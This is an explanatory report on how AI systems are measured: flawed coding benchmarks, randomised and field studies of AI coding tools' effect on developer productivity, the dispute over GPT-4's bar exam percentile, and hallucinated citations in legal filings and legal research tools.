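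OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. In one task, the instructions show a line of text beginning with one space, but the hidden tests require two. Other tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete repair can pass. Since some faults lower scores and others raise them, nobody can correct a score of 80% by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

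DeepSWE provides better evidence because people write new tasks and tests for it instead of taking them from a project's history. One task is to add a step option to the way a small programming language selects parts of a list. The solutions need about 5.5 times as many lines of code as those in SWE-bench Pro, and the instructions are shorter. GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 58%, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* (2026). A model can't have memorised repairs that nobody had written before, so these scores show that agents can do substantial programming work on real projects. On SWE-bench Pro, however, Opus 4.8 scored higher than GPT-5.5, at 69.2% to 58.6%, so a single benchmark is not a good basis for choosing between leading models.

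Passing tests is also a lower standard than writing code that an experienced engineer would be happy to maintain. Senior SWE-Bench, from the company Snorkel AI (2026), scores solutions on quality as well as on whether they work. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first place with 34.7%.

### Early trials: Copilot and similar tools

The best-known figure for Copilot's effect on productivity comes from an experiment with one small programming task. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) hired 95 freelance programmers in May and June 2022 and randomly gave 45 of them access to Copilot. The researchers worked at Microsoft, GitHub and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each programmer had to write a toy web server in JavaScript that reads a request and returns the right file or an error code. They could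 see the 12 tests their code had to pass, and earned $160 if they finished within half an hour but $20 if they took more than two and a half hours.

Thirty-five people in each group finished the task. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, and those without it took 161. "55.8% faster" therefore means 55.8% less time. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction was 21% to 89%, so the true effect on this task could have been much smaller or larger, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

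The result became the most repeated productivity figure in the literature that *Vibe Coding* reviews, but every later study of a broader population has found a smaller effect. The task suited Copilot unusually well because it was short and self-contained, and many similar programs were probably in the training data. Peng and colleagues warned that they had not studied large collaborative projects or code quality.

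In three field experiments, Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company each gave a random subset of their developers an assistant that completes code. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined the results for 4,867 developers and found that those using the assistant completed 26.08% more tasks. The standard error of 10.3 points implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt the assistant and gained more from it. These experiments provide stronger evidence than the web server experiment because the participants were doing their normal jobs, although a count of finished tasks doesn't show how large or useful each one was.

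### Experienced developers who worked more slowly

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, got the opposite result. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers of well-known open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. They listed 246 tasks that they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each.

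METR used a simulated coin toss to decide whether a developer could use AI on each task. The task list was fixed in advance, so developers could not appear more productive by splitting one task into several. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor that includes an agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterward they still believed they had saved 20%. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the true effect may have been small, but a saving as large as anyone expected was very unlikely.

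Becker and colleagues labelled what the developers were doing in 84 hours of screen recordings. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the model and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up the AI's code. They said the tools lacked the unwritten knowledge developers had built up over years of work on the project. The slowdown was larger on tasks the developers knew more about. These explanations are tentative, because 246 tasks are too few to test many causes separately.

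METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then many developers were using more capable agents. The original developers took 18% less time with AI (range: 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (range: 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

METR (2026) considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that an agent could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, which are the tasks where the tool helps most. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how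 long each task took. The second experiment is weak evidence of a speed-up, but it shows that many experienced developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

Asking people how much time they save is easier than running a trial, but the answers can be badly wrong. The open-source developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, while the freelancers in the web server experiment underestimated their gain, putting it at 35%. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial.

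### A company that tried to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The company put no limit on spending for AI tools.

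Developers went from an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To find out how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using the tools, and used colleagues in the same month to account for changes that affected everyone. Their main estimate uses a model of this form:

$$\log y_{it} = \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \beta_1 A_{it} + \beta_2 \log(1 + C_{i,t-1}) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

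Here $y_{it}$ is the number of pull requests by developer $i$ in month $t$, $\alpha_i$ is that developer's usual level, $\gamma_t$ captures anything that affected the whole company that month, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the unexplained remainder. $A_{it}$ is 1 if the developer used AI that month and 0 otherwise, and $C_{i,t-1}$ is the number of lines AI had written for them up to the month before. The estimate for $\beta_1$ is 0.11, which means pull requests rise by about 12% when a developer starts using AI. With the gain from accumulated use, the total effect by April 2026 was 0.38, or about 46% more pull requests ($e^{0.38} \approx 1.46$).

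Each developer's own use of AI therefore increased their output by a factor of about 1.5. The rest of the rise reached all the developers at the same time. It may have come from better models or automated reviewers, or from something unrelated to AI, so the full effect of AI is between 1.5 and 2.09. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because developers chose when and how much to use AI, and productive people accumulate AI-written code faster. Other methods of estimating the effect of adoption gave smaller results, one of which was not statistically significant.

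The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But the company's spending on Claude Code, its main agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

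The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. This makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but it doesn't rule out defects nobody had noticed yet or code that will be hard to maintain. The number of people reviewing code grew by half, while the number of pull requests more than tripled. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

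Other organisations may not have cut back on review as much. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with AI-written code was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after the researchers adjusted for who contributed each pull request.

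### More code than finished software

Developers can open twice as many pull requests without producing twice as much software that people can use. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers and used records from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, to see when each started using AI tools. They matched every adopter with a similar developer from the same week one year earlier. Comparing adopters with non-adopters from the same week would have been less reliable, because many of the non-adopters were probably using AI privately.

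Code completion raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The further a measure was from the writing of code, the smaller the effect of using all three:

| Measure | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
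| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The researchers attribute this pattern to human bottlenecks. Somebody still has to decide what to build, review the code and prepare a release, and having more code doesn't make those jobs go away. In their model, if the amount of material arriving at one stage of the work rises by a factor $A$ while human effort at that stage stays the same, the stage's output rises by a factor of

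$$G = \left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

The parameter $\theta$ describes how strongly the stage's output depends on the incoming material, and $\sigma$ describes how easily that material can replace human effort. The researchers estimate $\sigma$ at 0.25, so $\rho$ is −3. If $\theta$ is 0.5, doubling the amount of code would raise output by 21%, and an unlimited amount would raise it by only 26%. To raise output further, the company would need more reviewers or AI that can take over some of the reviewing.

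Demirer and colleagues also looked at the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores and SourceForge, a site that distributes software. The number of new applications had generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new applications in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. Many of the additional applications may be poor, or users may need more time to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for themselves, so it can't show whether businesses are getting more benefit than app users.

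Developers choose when to adopt a tool, and may do so just as they start a busy project. The researchers reduced this problem by matching adopters with people who had been equally active, but couldn't randomise adoption. Their estimate for code completion, about 36% more commits in the detailed analysis, is higher than the 26% increase in completed tasks in the company experiments, though within its margin of error. The absolute numbers may therefore be somewhat too high. The decline from code to releases is harder to explain this way, because all the figures come from the same developers.

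### Why the results differ

The studies asked different people to do different work with different tools:

| Study | Tools | People and work | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Copilot, 2022 | 95 freelancers, one small new program | 55.8% less time |
| Cui and colleagues | Code completion | 4,867 company developers, normal work | 26% more tasks |
| Becker and colleagues | Cursor, early 2025 | 16 experts on large, familiar projects | 19% more time |
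| METR's second experiment | Agents, from August 2025 | 57 open-source developers | 4% to 18% less time, uncertain |
| He and colleagues | Cursor and Claude Code, 2025–26 | 802 developers at one company | About 1.5 times the pull requests |
| Demirer and colleagues | Completion and agents, 2022–26 | Over 100,000 GitHub developers | 180% more commits, 30% more releases |

The age of the code probably matters a lot. At the company that wanted to double its output, adopting AI raised pull requests by 44% in projects created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase wasn't statistically significant. This fits the large gain on a new web server and the slowdown on open-source projects that were ten years old on average.

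Experience has a less consistent effect. Beginners gained more from code completion in the early trials, but the company's junior and senior engineers gained about equally from agents. Knowing a project very well may matter more than years of experience, since someone who knows the code that well can often make a change faster than they can explain it to a model and check the result.

Better tools must account for some of the improvement after early 2025, but how much is unclear. Demirer and colleagues found that the effects grew around the launches of major new models. A study by He and colleagues found no additional gain for AI users after three such launches, though by then few developers without AI remained for comparison. People also need time to learn the tools. A study that stopped soon after adoption would have found a gain of about 12% at this company and missed most of the eventual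 effect.

Finally, estimates of productivity depend heavily on what researchers count. An agent that writes long-winded code increases the number of lines without helping anyone, and the same developers can appear 17 times or 1.3 times as productive depending on the measure. Time spent on tasks chosen in advance is the most trustworthy measure of speed, but METR's second experiment showed that it has become difficult to find people who will do such tasks without AI.

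### How much code AI now writes

AI writes most of the new code at some of the companies that develop it. In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*). Anthropic said that AI writes more than 80% of the new production code it merges (Ghosh, 2026, *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic*).

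The figures are lower elsewhere. In a Sonar survey, technology professionals estimated that AI generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. In the open-source AI projects covered by *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, at least 17% of pull requests contained traceable AI-written code by the end of the period studied. The real share is probably higher, since developers can paste in generated code without leaving a trace.

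People still choose the tasks and decide what to keep, so a company where AI writes 80% of the code has automated less than 80% of its engineering. Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of the wider work its model directs. In September 2026, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

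## GPT-4's score on the Uniform Bar Exam

Half of the Uniform Bar Exam consists of written answers, which a person has to grade, whereas a computer can check a program by running it. Two of the researchers who tested GPT-4 graded its written answers themselves. OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 scored in the "top 10%" also depends on which test takers it is compared with.

### The exam

Candidates for a US bar exam have usually spent four years at university and three at law school, and most also pay for a preparation course. About one in five still fails on the first attempt.

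The Uniform Bar Exam (UBE) is a shared version that most states use, and candidates can take their score from one of these states to another. States first gave it in February 2011, according to The Bar Examiner's *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)*. The exam takes 12 hours over two days and has three parts:

| Part | Questions | Time | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multistate Bar Exam | 200 multiple-choice questions | 6 hours | 200 |
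| Multistate Essay Exam | 6 essays | 3 hours | 120 |
| Multistate Performance Test | 2 practical writing tasks | 3 hours | 80 |

The multiple-choice section has 25 questions on each of seven subjects, such as contracts and criminal law, and 25 experimental questions, according to Bommarito and Katz's *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022). Candidates have less than two minutes for each question. Each essay question describes a situation and asks how the law applies to it. In the performance test, candidates use a file of facts and a small library of legal sources to write a document such as a memo. They have to rely on the sources provided, even where those sources contradict real law.

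The states grade the written answers. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which designs the exam, then scales the written scores to the multiple-choice scores so that the two halves have about the same average and spread. A candidate's written score therefore depends partly on how their answers compare with other candidates' answers.

Each state sets its own pass mark. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) lists marks from 260 in states such as Alabama and Minnesota to 273 in Arizona, and the most common is 270. There is generally no minimum for any one part, so a strong multiple-choice score can make up for weak essays. Some states also require an ethics exam or a test of local law, which GPT-4 didn't take.

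States have begun to replace the version of the Uniform Bar Exam that GPT-4 took, and its last sitting will be in February 2028 (NCBE, 2026). In July 2026, 2,640 people completed the first sitting of its successor, according to NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026).

### How the researchers tested GPT-4

The legal scholars Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito had tested GPT-3.5 on the multiple-choice part of the exam in 2022. Its best result, 50.3%, was too low to pass. They tested GPT-4 on the written parts as well, working with two co-authors from the legal technology company Casetext, Shang Gao and Pablo Arredondo.

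Arredondo co-founded Casetext, which had recently launched CoCounsel, an AI assistant for lawyers. The company confirmed that CoCounsel ran on GPT-4, according to LawNext's *GPT Takes the Bar Exam Again* (2023). The researchers used an early version of GPT-4 and released their results as part of OpenAI's launch event, according to Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Just the Beginning*. OpenAI and Casetext both stood to gain from a high score. Their interest in the result matters more for the essays than for the multiple-choice questions, which have an official answer key. The team published GPT-4's essays and the grades, so anyone can check them.

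For the multiple-choice part, the researchers used a full-length practice exam of official questions from past sittings. They wrote two prompts that told GPT-4 to respond as if it were taking the bar exam and to rank its three best answers. One prompt also asked it to justify its choice and cite legal authority. The researchers tried each prompt at three temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses the next piece of text. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 18 complete exams.

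GPT-4 got 75.7% of the questions right, averaged over all runs. OpenAI found none of the questions in GPT-4's training data, though *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, a 2025 paper on legal reasoning, points out that outsiders can't verify this.

The results varied by subject:

| Subject | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Student average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 88.1% | 48.5% | 70% |
| Evidence | 85.2% | 49.8% | 65% |
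| Criminal law and procedure | 81.1% | 46.3% | 71% |
| Real property | 79.7% | 67.8% | 65% |
| Constitutional law | 69.4% | 54.2% | 72% |
| Torts | 64.9% | 43.2% | 71% |
| Civil procedure | 61.1% | 34.9% | 59% |
| All subjects | 75.7% | 49.2% | 68% |

GPT-4 beat the student average in five of the seven subjects. These averages come from an NCBE study platform, so they may differ from results on the real exam. GPT-4's rankings of the four answer choices also show that its knowledge was uneven. The right answer was among its top two choices for 97% of contracts questions, but it ranked the right answer last for roughly 15% of questions on torts, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence.

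The written questions came from the July 2022 exam, ten months after GPT-4's training cutoff. The researchers gave GPT-4 one sub-question at a time because it wrote more detailed answers that way. Two of them, a tenured law professor and a licensed attorney, compared the answers with samples that state bars publish and agreed on a grade out of six for each. In most states, four or higher is a pass. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 on the essays, with scores ranging from 3.5 in civil procedure to 5.0 in evidence, while ChatGPT averaged 3.0.

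Part of the evidence question was about whether a court should allow an expert's testimony. GPT-4 identified all four conditions in the federal rule, while ChatGPT missed one and digressed to a different rule. GPT-4 made serious mistakes elsewhere. It struggled to determine who should get the assets of an invalid trust, and it misapplied the Rule Against Perpetuities, a notoriously difficult rule about future interests in property.

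Katz and colleagues expected the performance test to be harder for GPT-4, because it requires candidates to set aside what they know about real law. One task concerned a marriage with links to two fictional states, Franklin and Columbia. GPT-4 correctly answered that Columbia's law governed the annulment, and that a Franklin court could annul the marriage but couldn't divide property outside the state. ChatGPT got both points wrong. Over the two tasks, GPT-4 averaged 4.2 and ChatGPT 2.8.

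The final scores were:

| Part | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 157 | 116 |
| Essays | 84 | 60 |
| Performance test | 56 | 37 |
| Total | 297 | 213 |

OpenAI reported a score of 298 for GPT-4 and identified the model that scored 213 as GPT-3.5. Its GPT-4 score is one point higher than the 297 reported elsewhere because it reflects an earlier multiple-choice score of 158.

A grade of 4.2 out of 6 is 70%, and GPT-4's written scores match that proportion, with 84 of the 120 essay points and 56 of the 80 performance points. Official scores depend on how other candidates did, so even if every grade was fair, GPT-4's 140 points for the written half are only an estimate of what it would have received in a real sitting.

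### Where the "top 10%" came from

A score of 297 or 298 is well above the pass mark, but it doesn't show what share of test-takers GPT-4 outscored. NCBE doesn't publish percentiles for the exam. In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Martínez tried to find the source of OpenAI's percentile. OpenAI's report cites sources for its exam percentiles, but none of them covers the bar exam.

The percentile claim probably originated in a footnote in the March 2023 draft by Katz and colleagues. They wrote that GPT-4's score would approach the 90th percentile on a chart "from a recent exam administration". Others soon exaggerated the claim as they repeated it. A *Forbes* headline read "GPT-4 Beats 90% of Lawyers Trying to Pass the Bar", although most people who take the exam aren't lawyers yet.

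The best-known charts come from Illinois, which published percentiles for a similar exam of its own until it adopted the UBE in July 2019. A score of 300 is at the 90th percentile on the February 2019 chart but at the 70th on the July 2018 chart, where GPT-4's 298 is at about the 68th.

The difference arises because many people who fail in July try again in February, and repeaters do much worse. In Illinois, 426 of the 710 candidates in February 2021 were repeating the exam. In February 2023, 35% of repeaters there passed, compared with 62% of first-time candidates. On the 2019 February chart, 58% of candidates scored below 270, so GPT-4 outscored 90% of a group in which most people would have failed in a typical UBE state.

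### GPT-4 compared with first-time candidates

July is a better comparison, but nearly a quarter of July candidates nationally are also repeating the exam. Martínez therefore estimated how GPT-4 would rank among first-time takers, who averaged 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. Because NCBE scales the written half to match, Martínez assumed the same average there, for a total of 287.6.

The calculation also requires the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores are spread. NCBE doesn't publish this for total scores, so Martínez worked it out from New York's pass mark and the share of first-time candidates who passed. If scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, only one standard deviation fits both figures. The resulting percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 35 points.

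GPT-4's distance from the average, in standard deviations, is then:

$$z = \frac{298 - 287.6}{35} \approx 0.30$$

About 62% of a normal distribution lies below this point, so GPT-4 was at roughly the 62nd percentile. This estimate changes little with the standard deviation, because GPT-4's score is close to the average. A standard deviation of 30 would put it at the 64th percentile, and 40 at the 60th.

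The same curve gives an estimate of GPT-4's percentile among people who passed. About 31% of first-time candidates score below 270 and fail, and GPT-4 beat 62% of all first-time candidates. It therefore beat 31 of the 69 in every 100 who passed, or about 45% of them. Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile for this group, but the results section gives the 45th, which matches this calculation. The higher figure may come from rounding GPT-4's score up to 300, which Martínez's table puts at the 48th percentile.

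The estimates for each half of the exam are further apart:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4 did much better on the exam's multiple-choice questions than on its written sections. Even if the researchers graded its written answers correctly, its score on them was below the average for first-time test takers.

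The 15th percentile in the last row is probably too low. Martínez calculated it by removing everyone who scored below 135 on the written half, as if they had all failed. But someone with 130 on the written half and 145 on the multiple-choice half has 275 points and passes in every UBE state. Including people like this would raise GPT-4's rank somewhat, but it would still be in the lower part of the group.

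Percentiles among those who passed also call for some caution because candidates have little reason to aim for more than a pass. A 330 on the bar exam usually leads to the same licence as a 275, whereas a higher score on the LSAT, the law school admission test, can get someone into a better school.

GPT-4 still scored much higher than GPT-3.5. Martínez puts GPT-3.5 at about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates, lower than OpenAI's estimate of the 10th, and GPT-4 somewhat above the middle.

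### Repeating the multiple-choice test

Martínez also repeated the multiple-choice test, using the same two prompts but five temperatures, and ran each combination five times. Over these 50 exams, GPT-4 got 75.6% of the questions right, almost exactly the original result. Neither the temperature nor the choice of prompt made a significant difference, and the averages for the ten combinations ranged from 75.0% to 76.6%.

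The two prompts were quite similar, so Martínez tested two that differed more. One contained little more than "Please answer the following question", followed by the question and the four options. The other used the best settings from the earlier runs and added several sample questions with answers and explanations. GPT-4 scored 70.9% with the minimal prompt and 79.5% with the detailed one, a statistically significant difference.

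These results correspond to about 150 points on the multiple-choice half with the plain prompt and 164 with the detailed one. Adding the same 140 points for the written half would give GPT-4 totals of 290 and 304, which are at about the 53rd and 68th percentiles among first-time candidates. So the original multiple-choice score wasn't due to chance, but GPT-4 could do better, and a single percentile suggests more precision than the results support.

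### The essay grades

There is no answer key for checking the essay grades, and Martínez did not regrade the essays. He objected that Katz and colleagues departed from the official grading process in several ways.

Official graders get guidelines for assigning grades and a detailed list of the points each answer should cover. Katz and colleagues did not report using such a rubric. They relied on "representative good answers" from Maryland, whose examiners say these are not average passing answers but are not necessarily perfect either. Nobody outside the exam board knows what grades these answers received, so an essay that looks about as good as one of them might deserve a four or a six.

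Official graders also train before they start. Everyone grading a question in a given state marks the same 30 anonymous essays, and they compare results until they agree on what each grade means. The two authors were legal experts but reported no training in bar exam grading, and they knew they were reading GPT-4's work when they first graded it. They later gave samples to independent lawyers without identifying the writer, and those lawyers gave the same grades or higher ones. This is useful evidence against bias, but the lawyers apparently had no official rubric either.

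GPT-4's results on other exams give some reason for doubt. In OpenAI's tests, it did no better than GPT-3.5 on three exams that involve writing:

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GRE Writing (graduate school admission) | 4 of 6 (54th percentile) | 4 of 6 (54th percentile) |
| AP English Language (advanced high school course) | 2 of 5 (14th–44th) | 2 of 5 (14th–44th) |
| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) |
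| LSAT | 149 (40th) | 163 (88th) |
| Uniform Bar Exam | 213 (10th) | 298 (90th) |

Martínez finds it suspicious that GPT-4 improved so much on the bar exam, where half of the points are for writing, but not at all on these essays. GPT-4 also gained much less on the LSAT, 48 percentile points compared with 80 on the bar exam.

Bar exam essays test different skills from English essays, so the comparison is only suggestive. A candidate gets credit for naming the right rule and applying it to the facts, even in plain prose. GPT-4 also got the top score of 5 on AP US History, which includes essays that depend heavily on factual knowledge. A study that Martínez cites offers a closer comparison. Law professors graded GPT-4's answers to law school exams, and its grades ranged from C− in criminal law to B in tax, below average for the students.

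A small error in the essay grades would change GPT-4's rank a lot, because many candidates have scores close to the average. If GPT-4 had earned 131 points on the written half instead of 140, it would have dropped from the 42nd percentile of first-time candidates to the 24th on that half. Its total would have been 289, at about the 52nd percentile.

### The reply, and why the pass stands

Katz and Bommarito rejected the criticism when Martínez's draft appeared in May 2023, calling the 90th percentile a conservative estimate, according to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023). They said they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and compared the model with candidates from before the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have harmed later students' learning. But they agreed with Martínez that the lack of official score distributions makes any percentile hard to calculate.

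The main objection holds despite both arguments. More generous essay grades would have raised GPT-4's total, but OpenAI claimed the top 10% for a score of 298, which reaches the 90th percentile only in a group dominated by people retaking the exam. Both Illinois charts predate the pandemic, so it can't explain the gap between them. Martínez's estimate for first-time candidates, which uses an average that NCBE published in 2022, still puts GPT-4 at the 62nd percentile.

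The claim that GPT-4 passed is much more certain. Its score of 297 is 27 points above the usual pass mark and 24 above Arizona's, which is the highest. GPT-4 scored 157 on the multiple-choice half, a result that Martínez's replication supports, so it needed only 113 on the written half to reach 270. A written score of 113 is at about the 4th percentile of first-time candidates.

The margin looks smaller on the researchers' own grading scale. If an average of 4.2 out of 6 is worth 140 points, an average of about 3.4 is worth 113. GPT-4 would therefore have failed in most states if the graders had scored every answer almost a full grade too high. The independent lawyers' grades make an error that large unlikely, and Martínez accepts that the essay scores would have to be "wildly inaccurate" for GPT-4 to have failed.

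## Language models in legal work since the bar exam result

GPT-4's score of 297 was a clear pass, but the bar exam covers only part of what lawyers do. They also have to find the law that applies to a client's problem, check that it is still valid, draft documents and give advice. Since 2023, researchers have tested language models on several of these tasks, and the results show how well the exam score predicted performance on them.

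### The objection to exam scores

Soon after GPT-4's launch, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in AI Snake Oil that its exam results were poor evidence of how well it would do professional work. Their first concern was contamination, but they thought the results would be misleading even without it.

A model can answer a bar exam question it hasn't seen in training because it has almost certainly seen similar ones and can rely on shallower reasoning than a person would need. In legal work, there are sometimes no similar examples, such as when a client asks about a new technology or a recent court decision. The exam also favours subject knowledge, where models are strongest, over practical skills, which are hard to measure in a standardised test. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that a model could pass without the skills that the exam is supposed to indicate.

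The bar exam can be a weak test of legal ability for people, since they also memorise rules for it and passing doesn't prove that they can negotiate a settlement. It can be a still weaker test for language models, because a person who knows the rules of evidence has usually also learned to look up a case and read it.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, models that pass the exam should do much worse at finding sources or finishing a whole piece of work. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted researchers to study professionals using AI in their jobs, and several groups have since run similar studies with law students.

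### Mata v. Avianca and invented citations

In June 2023, three months after GPT-4's launch, a federal judge in Manhattan fined two lawyers for a brief that cited cases invented by ChatGPT. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions, the lawyers were trying to stop the airline Avianca from getting a personal injury claim dismissed. Their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, so they asked ChatGPT. At least six of the decisions they cited, including "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", did not exist.

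When the court and Avianca's lawyers questioned the citations, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel found that the two had acted in bad faith, largely because they had defended the citations instead of correcting them. He fined them and their firm $5,000, and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

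A hallucination is invented or false output from a language model. A model produces likely text, and a well-known legal rule appears in so many documents that likely text about it is usually correct. An obscure decision may appear in very few documents or none, but the model's training text contains so many other citations that it can still produce a convincing citation. The bar exam hardly tests for this, because candidates don't have to cite cases in their essays, and the performance test provides the sources.

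Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025. By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334 cases, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags information. He normally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material; an accusation by the other side isn't enough. However, he includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the alleged use of AI.

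The total leaves out invented citations that no judge noticed. It also depends on which countries make court records easy to search. Of the 2,184 cases listed on 12 October, 1,492 came from the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal software vendor. Most cases involve people who represented themselves, as Hicks notes, so lawyers account for fewer than half.

The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. The latest figures may rise as more decisions are found. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". But nobody knows how many filings AI has helped to write, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the count.

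### Errors in legal research tools

Legal publishers tried to solve the problem by having their tools look up documents before answering. In this method, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds relevant cases or statutes in a database, and the software adds them to the model's prompt so that the model can use their text in its answer. In February 2024, an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the research service Westlaw, said that RAG had cut hallucinations in one of its products "to nearly zero".

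Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested such claims with 202 questions, which they registered publicly in advance so that they couldn't choose questions according to the results. The set contained:

- 80 general research questions, including 20 from a bar exam preparation course
- 70 questions about recent changes in the law or disagreements between courts
- 30 questions about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion
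- 22 questions with a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for someone's solar panels

The researchers asked three commercial tools the questions between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or a false claim that a source supported a statement. Another grader, who hadn't seen the original grades, agreed with 85.4% of them in a sample of 48 answers.

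| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | over 1 in 6 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 1 in 3 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | over 1 in 6 |

GPT-4, which had to answer without looking anything up, hallucinated more often than any of the publishers' tools. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) therefore helped, but it fell far short of what the publishers had promised.

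Many of the errors were harder to spot than an invented case, because a lawyer who checked only whether the cited cases existed could miss them. Westlaw's tool described a Supreme Court decision as holding the opposite of what it held. In another answer, it wrote that Nebraska's supreme court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a point of federal law, which a state court cannot do. Lexis+ AI applied an abortion law standard that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

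These rates don't describe ordinary use in 2026. Many of the questions tested known weaknesses, although the tools also hallucinated often on the general questions. Westlaw's answers had more room for mistakes because they averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study seems to have used older versions of the products. But it also describes an April 2026 federal appeals court decision that found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, now a Westlaw product.

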